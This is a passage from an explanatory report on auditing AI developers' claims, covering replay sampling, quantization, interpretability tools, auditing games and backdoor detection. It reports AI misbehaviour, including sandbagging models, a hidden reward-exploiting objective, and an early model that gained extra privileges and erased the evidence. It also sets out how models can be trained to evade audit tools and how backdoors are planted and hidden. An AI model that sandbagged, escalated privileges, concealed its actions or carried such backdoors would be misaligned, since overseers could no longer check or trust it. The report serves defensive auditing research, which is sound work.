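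Bruckner considers three tiers of dishonest provider:

- An oblivious provider swaps the model without looking at the questions. The test is well suited to catching this.
- A filtering provider recognises known audit questions and sends those to the right model. Rewording the questions should make this harder, but Bruckner left an experiment on rewording for later.
- An emulating provider tries to reproduce the right model's answers to any simple question. Bruckner argues that doing this well would amount to running the right model.

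That last argument makes sense for a provider that is cutting costs. But a developer facing a safety audit could run the right model for questions about numbers and colours and another for questions about weapons, and the fingerprints would match. The method also needs a trusted reference. Bruckner suggests the vendor's own interface, but in a safety audit the vendor is the party being examined. The study did not cover models that always reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o-series.

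### When the developer names the reference

A July 2026 audit of open-weight models shows how much such checks depend on the reference model. Soon after a company publishes a model's weights, other people often upload copies with the refusals removed. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) tried to detect these copies by comparing each one with its base model. One signal was how much the copy's activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests. The other was whether the change in the weights was concentrated in a single direction, as it tends to be when someone removes refusals.

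With a trusted base model, the combined score separated 57 copies with their refusals removed from 37 harmlessly modified ones with an AUROC of 0.95, and it missed only four of the 57. An honest mix-up over which base model to use did little harm. When Hurtado compared one altered model with a version of its base from before it was trained to follow instructions, the weight signal still detected the change.

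But the audit failed when the uploader named a base model that had also lost its refusals. The two models then hardly differed, and both copies that Hurtado tested this way passed. A copy named as its own base always passes because the difference is zero. Neither trick requires any training. Hurtado also trained one small model to pass against the right base, so the audit needs a trusted reference, but that alone is not enough.

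Hurtado recommends a hash signed by the original publisher, or a record of the model's origins backed by hardware attestation. For a frontier model, the publisher is usually the developer under audit, so its signature is less reassuring. A hash that the developer published at release, before anyone had planned the audit, is better evidence because the developer could not have tailored the file to the tests. Replay has a similar weakness, because the developer could pass the safety tests with a safe model and the replay check with the model it actually serves. The auditor therefore has to check that the models used for both have the same hash.

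### Testing at the precision that customers get

Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights in fewer bits to save memory. This changes the weights slightly, so the model may behave differently. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) examined 51 combinations of model and quantization. For all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. The paper also cites evidence that quantization can activate harmful behaviour that the full-precision model suppresses. An auditor who tested only the full-precision version would miss this, so the tests have to cover the version customers get.

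The damage from quantization depends on how much the developer reduces the model's numerical precision. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found 8-bit versions safe for every model and medical benchmark it tested, but the losses at 4 bits depended heavily on the model and the task. In one case, the model that best kept its accuracy at 4 bits was the least safe.

Some apparent changes come from the test itself. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) scored one small model on the same 2,000 questions in several ways. Depending on the scoring method, the 4-bit version appeared to be 9.8 percentage points more accurate than the original or 13.6 points less accurate. An auditor should score both versions with more than one method before attributing a change to quantization.

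Precision also affects how strict the replay should be. As a shortcut for setting the tolerance, *DiFR* suggests measuring how much a mild reduction in precision changes the results and accepting any difference up to that size. But a developer could then make the same reduction in its product and still pass the check. *FlashProve-Next* avoids this by giving each number format its own model identity, so a change of format requires a new commitment.

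### How many answers to replay

Suppose that the developer sends 1% of its traffic to another model, and that replaying any of those answers exposes the switch. The chance that $n$ random replays all miss it is $0.99^n$. For this to fall to 5%, the auditor needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

so 299 replays give 95% confidence. The number is practically the same whether the service handles a million answers a day or a billion.

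If replaying requests exposes only half of the wrong answers, the auditor needs 598 replays. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check catches only 1% of those. About 3,000 replays are enough in that case.

False alarms add up in the same way. If 1% of honest answers fail the replay by chance, an honest developer has a 95% chance of at least one failure in 299. The auditor therefore needs either a much stricter threshold for failing a single answer or a second replay of each failure on the type of chip and software that produced the original. Comparing tokens may detect subtle changes only across a large batch of answers, so the auditor needs to compare activations to judge individual answers.

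### Routing by user or topic

The calculation assumes that the other model's answers appear in the sample as often as in the traffic the auditor cares about. Guo and colleagues also assume that the provider cheats on at least 10% of requests and can't tell the auditor's requests from anyone else's. These assumptions are reasonable for a provider that wants to save money, but a developer hiding dangerous behaviour needs to reroute only the requests that would reveal it. If these make up one request in 10,000, then 299 random replays have a 3% chance of including at least one, and the auditor would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. If only a few selected users get the other model, their share of the traffic may be too small for a random sample of practical size to include them.

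Companies already route requests by topic, often for safety reasons. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT could route a sensitive or emotional message to a stricter model, and that users would learn of the switch only if they asked. In June 2026, Fortune reported that Claude Fable 5 would silently downgrade some requests about advanced AI development, a practice Anthropic had disclosed in the model's safety documentation. After AI researchers protested, Anthropic made the change visible. It now passes such requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

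Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar fallback to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests that look risky. An auditor who tests Opus 5's hacking abilities through an ordinary account may therefore be partly measuring Opus 4.8, although none of this is evidence of cheating.

Accidental routing errors can also be very uneven, both over time and between platforms. In August 2025, Anthropic's servers misdirected some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, one of three infrastructure bugs that InfoQ (2025) described. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an unofficial summary of the company's account, reports that the share of misdirected requests was initially 0.8% and peaked at 16%. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's platform and was below 0.0004% on Google's. If replay had exposed every misdirected request, 299 replays at the initial 0.8% rate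 would have had a 91% chance of finding the problem. The same number on Google's platform would almost certainly have found nothing.

The auditor can reduce this problem by dividing the traffic into groups, for example by topic, type of customer and platform, and drawing 299 answers from each. Ten groups would take 2,990 replays. The auditor should sort the requests by their text, because a developer doing the sorting could put revealing ones in the wrong group. Sending the same question from accounts that differ in only one respect, such as country, also helps. If the developer has committed to the router as well as the model, the auditor can replay the router's decisions.

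These checks could still miss a rule that singles out one customer the auditor didn't think to consider. Attested hardware or zero-knowledge proofs could help if they covered every answer, but a sample of proofs could miss the rule just as a sample of replays could.

The auditor can fairly easily find the requests that matter most for the neutrality claim by searching the logs for the names of the developer and its competitors. A sample of 299 answers to those requests would be far more informative than 299 from all traffic, most of which would have nothing to do with these companies.

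## Inspecting internals when the model may have been trained to pass

If the auditor has the genuine weights, runs them on a machine the developer can't alter, and has confirmed that customers get the same model, examining the model's internals can reveal things that its answers don't. Apollo Research describes how Anthropic examined its model Claude Mythos Preview for signs that it suspected it was being tested. The model wrote that it suspected a test 0.8% of the time, but its activations showed signs of that suspicion 6.5% of the time.

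Anthropic was examining its own model and had little reason to fool itself. An outside auditor also has to consider that the developer may have trained the model so that its internals look innocent.

### What the tools take in and return

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations from an answer | A score for one property, such as lying |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one token | A short list of labelled features |
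| Logit lens | Activations from a middle layer | The words those activations point towards |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question in plain language | A written answer |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations at one token | A written description |
| Steering | A prompt, and a set of numbers to add to the activations | The model's altered answer |
| Checkpoint comparison | Two versions of a model | Differences in their weights or activations |
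| Auditing agent | A model and a choice of other tools | A list of suspected behaviours |

No single probe catches every kind of deception, as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) concludes from ten datasets. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and rewrites the activations $h$ at a token as a sum of a few of them,

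$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant and nearly all the strengths $f_i$ are zero. A language model then usually labels each direction by reading the texts that activate it most. The auditor sees the labels, which are themselves guesses.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool in which one language model describes activations in whole paragraphs and another tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activations $\hat{h}$ close to the originals $h$. The published versions score between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where always guessing the average activations scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1.

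Anthropic used this tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the tool's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. That led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

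A researcher can steer a model towards honesty by subtracting its average activations on dishonest answers from those on honest ones, then adding the difference to its activations while it writes. Hurtado's test, which compares checkpoints to find removed refusals, detected 90% of the altered models in families it had not been calibrated on and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones.

### What the auditing games found

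In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams who didn't know the objective tried to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only use the model through its interface failed. Because the successful teams had both, the result doesn't show how much looking inside the model helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tested a new tool they had developed by giving it to agents auditing the same model. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed without the training data.

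A game run by the UK AI Security Institute was much harder for the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. The red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, performed below their real ability unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, though two of these had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors. The auditors, called the blue team, had to identify the sandbagging models and could compare them with a small model they knew to be honest.

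The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running probes, and classified one model correctly. It suspected all three benign models and recommended only Cedar for deployment. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It classified two correctly this time, but still accused two of the three benign models. The scoring rules rewarded confident answers, so the team may have been less certain than it claimed.

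One of the benign models, Yew, was a copy of the small honest model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team estimated a 95% chance that it was sandbagging, because it looked like a large model but performed like a small one. Before accusing a developer of hiding an ability, an auditor needs a good reason to expect the model to have it.

The probes did better than the team realised. Their scores were clearly higher on Cedar across many tests, but the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The probes also gave false alarms when a harmless model used too many double negatives. Another harmless model looked suspicious because the team had compared its scores with too small a set of ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared with a larger set.

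After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders and found some suspicious features in the sandbagging models. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the original model had a label about explaining why it couldn't fulfil an unethical request, although the model had refused nothing. An auditor who saw only that label might well have accused an honest model.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of tools so far in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, in copies of one model. For each behaviour, they used two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An auditing agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

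| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many text fragments for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes the opening words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
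| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't look inside the model. Tools that did raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Honesty steering did the most harm because it made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

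The agent also failed to follow up on useful evidence. Sparse autoencoders found features about competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. The agent used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might make better use of the same tools.

AuditBench can't show how often these tools raise false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and wrong guesses aren't penalised. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) reports a test that did check for them. An automated auditor with access only to predictions found planted flaws in 32 medical prediction models in 96% of runs, but many of the other problems it reported failed a check on the model. Medical prediction models are much simpler than chatbots, but for both, a high detection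 rate means little unless the auditor also reports the false alarms.

### When a convincing explanation is wrong

A paragraph about a model's inner state is easier to read and believe than a list of features. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes an incident in which an early version of Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The autoencoder's descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. That would be an important finding in an audit, so the auditor needs to know how often such descriptions are true.

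The overall accuracy of these descriptions is hard to judge, because training rewards a description when the activations can be rebuilt from it, and a partly false description may still allow them to be rebuilt well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a monitoring model could pick out the true description. The model succeeded in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. When the alternative was a fluent copy of the true description with one, two or four claims falsified, the model succeeded in only 56% to 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

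*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reversed individual claims in the descriptions to see whether the rebuilt activations got worse. In one published version of the tool, they got worse for only about 2% of the prominent, specific claims. Bazzani and Mossing found that longer training kept improving the rebuilt activations but made the descriptions less useful for some auditing tasks. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout made them vague.

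Even accurate descriptions may not explain why a model did something. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted and asked an agent to predict whether a given change to the prompt would stop it. The agent predicted no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than it did by reading the transcript. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly connected them in only 0.6% of the cases where the change had an effect.

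Older research shows that a developer can also exploit such weaknesses deliberately. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race but looked harmless when examined with two popular explanation tools, LIME and SHAP. In 2023, Robert Geirhos and colleagues manipulated feature visualisations, which are pictures meant to show what a given part of an image-recognition network responds to. They built networks whose pictures were unrelated to how the networks processed real photographs, and proved that such pictures can't reliably explain an arbitrary network.

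### Training a model to pass

A developer who knows the auditor's tools can also train a language model to pass them. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations of this. Hurtado trained a small model to pass a checkpoint comparison, and it still gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test questions. The training lowered the model's scores only slightly, by one percentage point on a general knowledge test and six on a mathematics test.

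A clean result from a well-known tool is weak evidence if the developer might have trained the model to pass it. A suspicious result is more informative, because a developer is unlikely to train a model to produce one. It may still be a false alarm, so the auditor has to confirm it another way.

The rules of the UK game didn't allow the red team to train its models against tools that read internals. The blue team did badly anyway, and a developer wouldn't have to follow such a rule.

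### Whether a real behaviour would be easier to find

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by giving a finished model some extra training on that behaviour alone, which can leave unusually clear traces. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models using several methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers. Models that picked up the quirk during a normal stage of training were also often harder to read.

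The best results in that study came from comparing a model with an earlier version that didn't have the quirk. A real auditor would have to get that earlier version from the developer, and it might already have the behavior the auditor is looking for.

These findings suggest that real behaviours are harder to find than planted ones, but planted ones can also be harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a behaviour often damages the rest of the model, and some of the damaged models repeated themselves in ordinary conversation. When Wang and colleagues re-examined models from Szablewski and colleagues' study, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool might therefore work better on a healthy commercial model than on a damaged test model.

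Some of the failures of interpretability tools on *Pando* (2026), a benchmark that trains simple decision rules into models, may have been due to damaged models rather than poor tools. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the benchmark's models by a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on the models that had regained the most general ability. This weakens the benchmark paper's argument that tools that struggle in such a favourable setting are unlikely to solve the harder problem of a real audit.

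Real auditors also have some advantages over players in an auditing game. They can ask for earlier checkpoints and training records and can interview staff, whereas the UK blue team wasn't allowed to work out which models the red team had started from. But the blue team knew it was looking for sandbagging, and a real auditor may not know what to look for. A success rate from a game is therefore useful for comparing tools, but not for estimating how likely a real audit is to miss something.

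### Committing early and keeping some tools private

As with other tests, the developer should publish a hash of the weights before the auditor names any tools. But all the tools described so far are public, so the developer could have prepared the model for them beforehand. Once the auditor names the tools in a report, the developer can also prepare its next model for them.

An auditor can therefore keep some tools private, which makes evasion harder but doesn't rule it out. This only works on a machine whose activity the developer can't see. The UK game gives some idea of how well private tools work, because the red team couldn't train against the blue team's probes. The probes picked out Cedar, but the red team correctly guessed which harmless habits would set them off, and those false alarms made the results harder to use. Hurtado also cites research in which models learned to evade monitors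 they hadn't been trained against.

Private tools also make the audit harder for readers to check, and an auditor could run several and report only the most striking result. To prevent this, the auditor can publish a hash of each tool and its pass mark before the audit, then show both to a second auditor afterwards. The judging rules for the clinical test were fixed before any run for a similar reason.

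### Using methods that fail in different ways

Suppose an auditor has three tools that each find a hidden behaviour 40% of the time. If their failures were independent, at least one would find it with probability $1 - 0.6^3$, or about 78%. But if each tool also wrongly flags 11% of clean models, and these errors are independent too, at least one will flag a clean model about 30% of the time.

Tools often fail on the same models. In one group of AuditBench models, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two tools that don't use internals all helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation that it usually missed with chat alone. In the hardest group, none of the 12 added tools raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine lowered it. An auditor who has already applied three tools to a model like those gains very little from a fourth.

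Combining tools works better when they detect different things. Hurtado's signal from activations had an AUROC of 0.84 and the one from weights 0.90, while the two together reached 0.95. In AuditBench, Petri's summaries helped the agent find models that gave in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But they made the agent worse at finding models that withheld information to protect animals, which it did in 37 runs instead of 60. An auditor could run such tools separately and compare the results at the end, so that one tool's leads don't distract from another's.

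### Testing by intervention

An auditor can test a suspected cause by editing the prompt. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, a Gemma model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 attempts. The names had misled the model, which they learned without interpreting any activations. A full investigation of this kind costs about one or two dollars.

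Researchers can also intervene on activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the tool's description to a mouse and converted the edited text back into activations. They then steered the model with the resulting difference in activations, and it changed the rhyme about half the time. The description had therefore captured something that influenced the answer, although the intervention was unreliable.

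An auditor can suppress the internal activity that seems to represent a model's suspicion that it is being tested, then check whether the model behaves worse. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common.

Interventions can also create the behaviour they are meant to reveal, as honesty steering did in AuditBench. Adding random noise to the weights gave ambiguous results in the UK study. At the best noise level, accuracy rose by an average of 9% on tasks where a model was sandbagging and by 4% on tasks where it wasn't, but the difference wasn't consistent. The auditor should therefore repeat each intervention on a model known to be clean, and try a random change of the same size. If these have the same effect, the original result is weak evidence about the model under audit.

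### Fine-tuning to draw out what the model hides

The most effective method in the UK game was to train a model on a single correct solution to a test question. This brought out the full hidden ability of both sandbagging models, although the blue team ran out of time to try it on the task where Oak was sandbagging. It would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points. But training on one solution also raised a benign model's score on hard science questions by 10 points, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

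That matters less if the claim is about what a model can do. To check whether a model can help with a cyberattack, the auditor can train it on a correct example and measure the result, without deciding whether the earlier failure was deliberate. The training has to be on the task in question, because training on other tasks did not reveal what Oak was hiding. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model with goals of its own might perform well during training and still underperform elsewhere.

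Tendencies are harder to test this way, because enough training can teach almost any model almost any behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, therefore restrict how much the model can learn. They add a small set of trainable weights to the model, update only a random fraction $p$ of them on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, and score how strongly the model then shows it. The score $e(p)$ is compared with the score when all the added weights are trainable:

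$$R = \frac{e(p)}{e(1)}.$$

A model that already has the tendency should need fewer trainable weights to show it, so its $R$ should be higher at small $p$. Earlier researchers needed a large search to find prompts that made one Qwen model pretend to have run code. With 5% of the added weights trainable, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours the same search had not found. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from a clean one, even though the examples it used were only related to the planted behaviour. Kane and colleagues chose models whose behaviour was already fairly clear, and they did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

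The auditor has to guess the behaviour in advance, which is easier when a claim specifies it. For the neutrality claim, the auditor could train the model to praise its developer and, separately, to praise a competitor, then compare the two values of $R$. Nobody has reported trying this. A difference could have an innocent cause, such as more training material about the developer, so the auditor would want to repeat the comparison on other companies' models.

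Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, avoid having to guess by training a second model, the student, on the suspect model's answers to ordinary questions. They hoped the student would pick up the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it. Across 14 AuditBench models, the average rate of confession under direct questioning rose from 22% for the originals to 65% for the students. The student figure is the highest rate reached at any point in training.

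The method worked much less well on models with the stronger training against confession and on students built from a different base model. Ideally, the auditor would use an earlier checkpoint of the suspect model as the student, which the developer would again have to supply.

Confessions can also be false. Prasanna and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model that had no planted behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, its student confessed at most 1.5% of the time. But it confessed to promoting itself or its fictional developer 16.5% of the time, compared with 97% for the student of the model that did this. A confession of loyalty to the developer is therefore among the least reliable, and an auditor testing the neutrality claim would need a clean model for comparison before counting it as evidence.

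## Looking for planted backdoors, and what no search can rule out

The neutrality claim includes the claim that no input makes the model covertly favour its developer. A backdoor is hidden behaviour set off only by an input known to whoever planted it. One that favoured the developer would make the claim false without changing the model's ordinary answers. The auditor has to look for it without knowing what the input is, or whether there is one.

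*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small example of a backdoored model. The model answers questions about capital cities correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong answer. But when the question begins with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggests. The trigger is four tokens long and the vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about $5.8 \times 10^{18}$ possible phrases of that length. Testing them all at a million per second would take roughly 185,000 years.

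### Searching for the trigger

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to find better ways to detect backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. In trigger inversion, the auditor adds a blank slot to some ordinary inputs and works out what to put there to make the model change its answers.

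Because words are discrete, gradients can't guide this search directly. The scanner PICCOLO therefore fills the slot with a mixture of every word in the vocabulary, $\sum_i p_i e_i$, where $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents word $i$ and the shares $p_i$ sum to 1. It shifts the shares towards words that change the answers, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the leading candidates. On 3,839 text classifiers, about half of them backdoored, its AUROC was around 0.9.

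An auditor doesn't know what change a backdoor would cause in a chat model, because the model can write almost anything, whereas a classifier has only a few possible outputs. The scanner BAIT therefore searches for the hidden reply instead of the trigger. It places each token in the vocabulary at the start of the reply to many ordinary questions and checks whether the model continues with the same sentence every time. This works because a model trained to recite a fixed sentence tends to complete it once it has the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task. It also got a perfect score in TrojAI's language-model round.

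That round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. TrojAI's evaluators also took four detectors that had perfect scores and ran them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst were close to chance. Weak backdoors aren't always harder to find. In an earlier round on question answering, the median loss was below 0.05. But someone who plants a backdoor and can use the trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time. BAIT also relies on the backdoor producing a fixed reply, whereas a model that secretly favoured its developer could do so in different words each time.

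Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reveal its own training examples. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. A backdoored model often responds by reproducing examples from the data that planted the backdoor, trigger included. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings, collects strings that keep recurring, and tests them as possible triggers. It looks for three signs:

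- The tokens after the trigger pay it little attention, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.
- The model's output becomes less random.
- The output differs sharply from the output without the candidate.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

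According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of correctly clearing all 13. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor from fine-tuning examples. A developer that wrote the backdoor directly into the weights would leave no such examples to extract.

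Triggers based on meaning are harder to find than fixed phrases. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internals, assuming the auditor already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that gets close. When a model's trigger contained the word "DEPLOYMENT", the method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor could use such suggestions to decide what to investigate, but not as proof.

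### Reading the weights

Weight analysis examines a model's weights for traces of a backdoor. It is fast and doesn't require the auditor to run a suspect model. In TrojAI it worked best on small models, when the team had a collection of other models for comparison, and Reese and colleagues found it much less effective on large ones. Khilar cites a similar decline for classifiers that detect poisoned adapters, which are small sets of weights added to an existing model. The classifiers' AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

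Khilar's own method needs no examples of backdoored models. It subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token $t$, which gives a raw score $s_t$. The raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning the same base model tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the data. In two unrelated clean models, the rankings of tokens had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each score with those from a few clean fine-tuned models:

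$$Z_t = \frac{s_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the clean models' scores for that token. In the capital-cities model, the highest-ranked token was "ledger". The method found an exact trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in Khilar's main test, on two models with fewer than 500 million parameters each.

Khilar then tested the method against a planter who knew the statistic and trained the model to keep it low. The method failed every time, while the backdoor still worked on every triggered test question and the model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same. Even when the method finds a trigger token, it identifies only a trace of the backdoor. After Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

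Like other comparisons between checkpoints, the method can miss a backdoor that the base model already contains. TrojAI teams developed some detectors that need little or no reference material. One of the most successful detectors trains several student models to imitate the suspect model, then checks whether the suspect model differs from them in unusual ways.

### Watching for unusual activity

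An auditor can also look for anomalies in a model's activations. TrojAI's evaluators trained probes to distinguish inputs with a trigger from inputs without one. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.935 when the evaluators used the best layer for each backdoor. They were nearly perfect when the hidden reply had come immediately after the trigger in training, but scored only 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text.

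*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that features from sparse autoencoders separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so suppressing a suspicious feature may leave the backdoor working. In both studies, the researchers already knew the triggers.

Other probes don't need the trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes trained on generic pairs of contrasting statements that had an AUROC above 0.99 on models built to misbehave when triggered. An auditor who already replays a sample of customer traffic could run such a probe on the resulting activations with little extra compute. The probe could catch a backdoor in use, but a random sample would probably miss a rarely used trigger.

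All these approaches can produce false alarms, because clean models also learn shortcuts that look like backdoors. For example, an image classifier may associate cows with grass so strongly that a patch of grass changes its answer. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural" Trojans. To test the neutrality claim, an auditor could search for phrases that make the model praise its developer, but would certainly find some even in a clean model, since a user can ask for praise. A phrase is suspicious only if it has no evident connection to praise and doesn't have the same effect for other companies.

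A clean scan should reassure an auditor less if the developer could have prepared for it. Suppose the auditor initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 10%, and the scanner finds 88% of backdoors without raising false alarms. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 1.3%. If the developer has trained the model to evade the scanner every time, the chance stays at 10%. None of the published detection rates come from frontier models. TrojAI left models with more than seven billion parameters, advanced reasoning models and AI agents largely unexamined.

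### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Cryptographers have proved that some kinds of model can contain backdoors that better tools would not help auditors find, though such tools might fix the failures described so far. They call a backdoor computationally undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one by more than a negligible margin. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. These theorems usually assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, as the security of online banking does.

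Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved the first such results in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). One result applies to auditors who can only query the model. If secure digital signatures exist, a developer can add a backdoor to any classifier such that no efficient auditor can find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. With a secret key, the developer can slightly change any input to get the answer it wants. Seeing examples of these altered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key make new ones.

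An auditor with only black-box access therefore can't establish that a classifier has no backdoor, however many inputs they try. The theorem doesn't cover auditors who can inspect the weights, so it is also an argument for giving auditors deeper access.

The second set of results covers auditors who have the weights, but only for two simple kinds of network. One uses random Fourier features, which are random waves that the model combines to make predictions. The other has a single hidden layer with random weights. The proofs assume that certain problems are hard: a lattice problem called Continuous Learning With Errors for the first network, and sparse principal component analysis, which involves finding a faint pattern in noisy data, for the second.

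In both cases the developer runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The backdoor remains undetectable even if the developer shows the auditor the data and those numbers. An auditor therefore cannot rule out a backdoor by checking afterwards that the numbers look random.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided the developer obfuscates them afterwards. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. The theorem requires a strong version called indistinguishability obfuscation, which hides which of two equivalent programs of the same size the developer started with. It also assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy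 to compute but hard to reverse.

This theorem compares a backdoored obfuscated network with a clean obfuscated one. Developers might want to obfuscate a model to protect trade secrets or private training data, but current obfuscation methods are far too inefficient for practical use. An auditor could reasonably treat an obfuscated model as a refusal of white-box access. Kalavasis and colleagues' version for language models also assumes a way to hide messages in ordinary text.

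### Backdoors that no test at all can reliably detect

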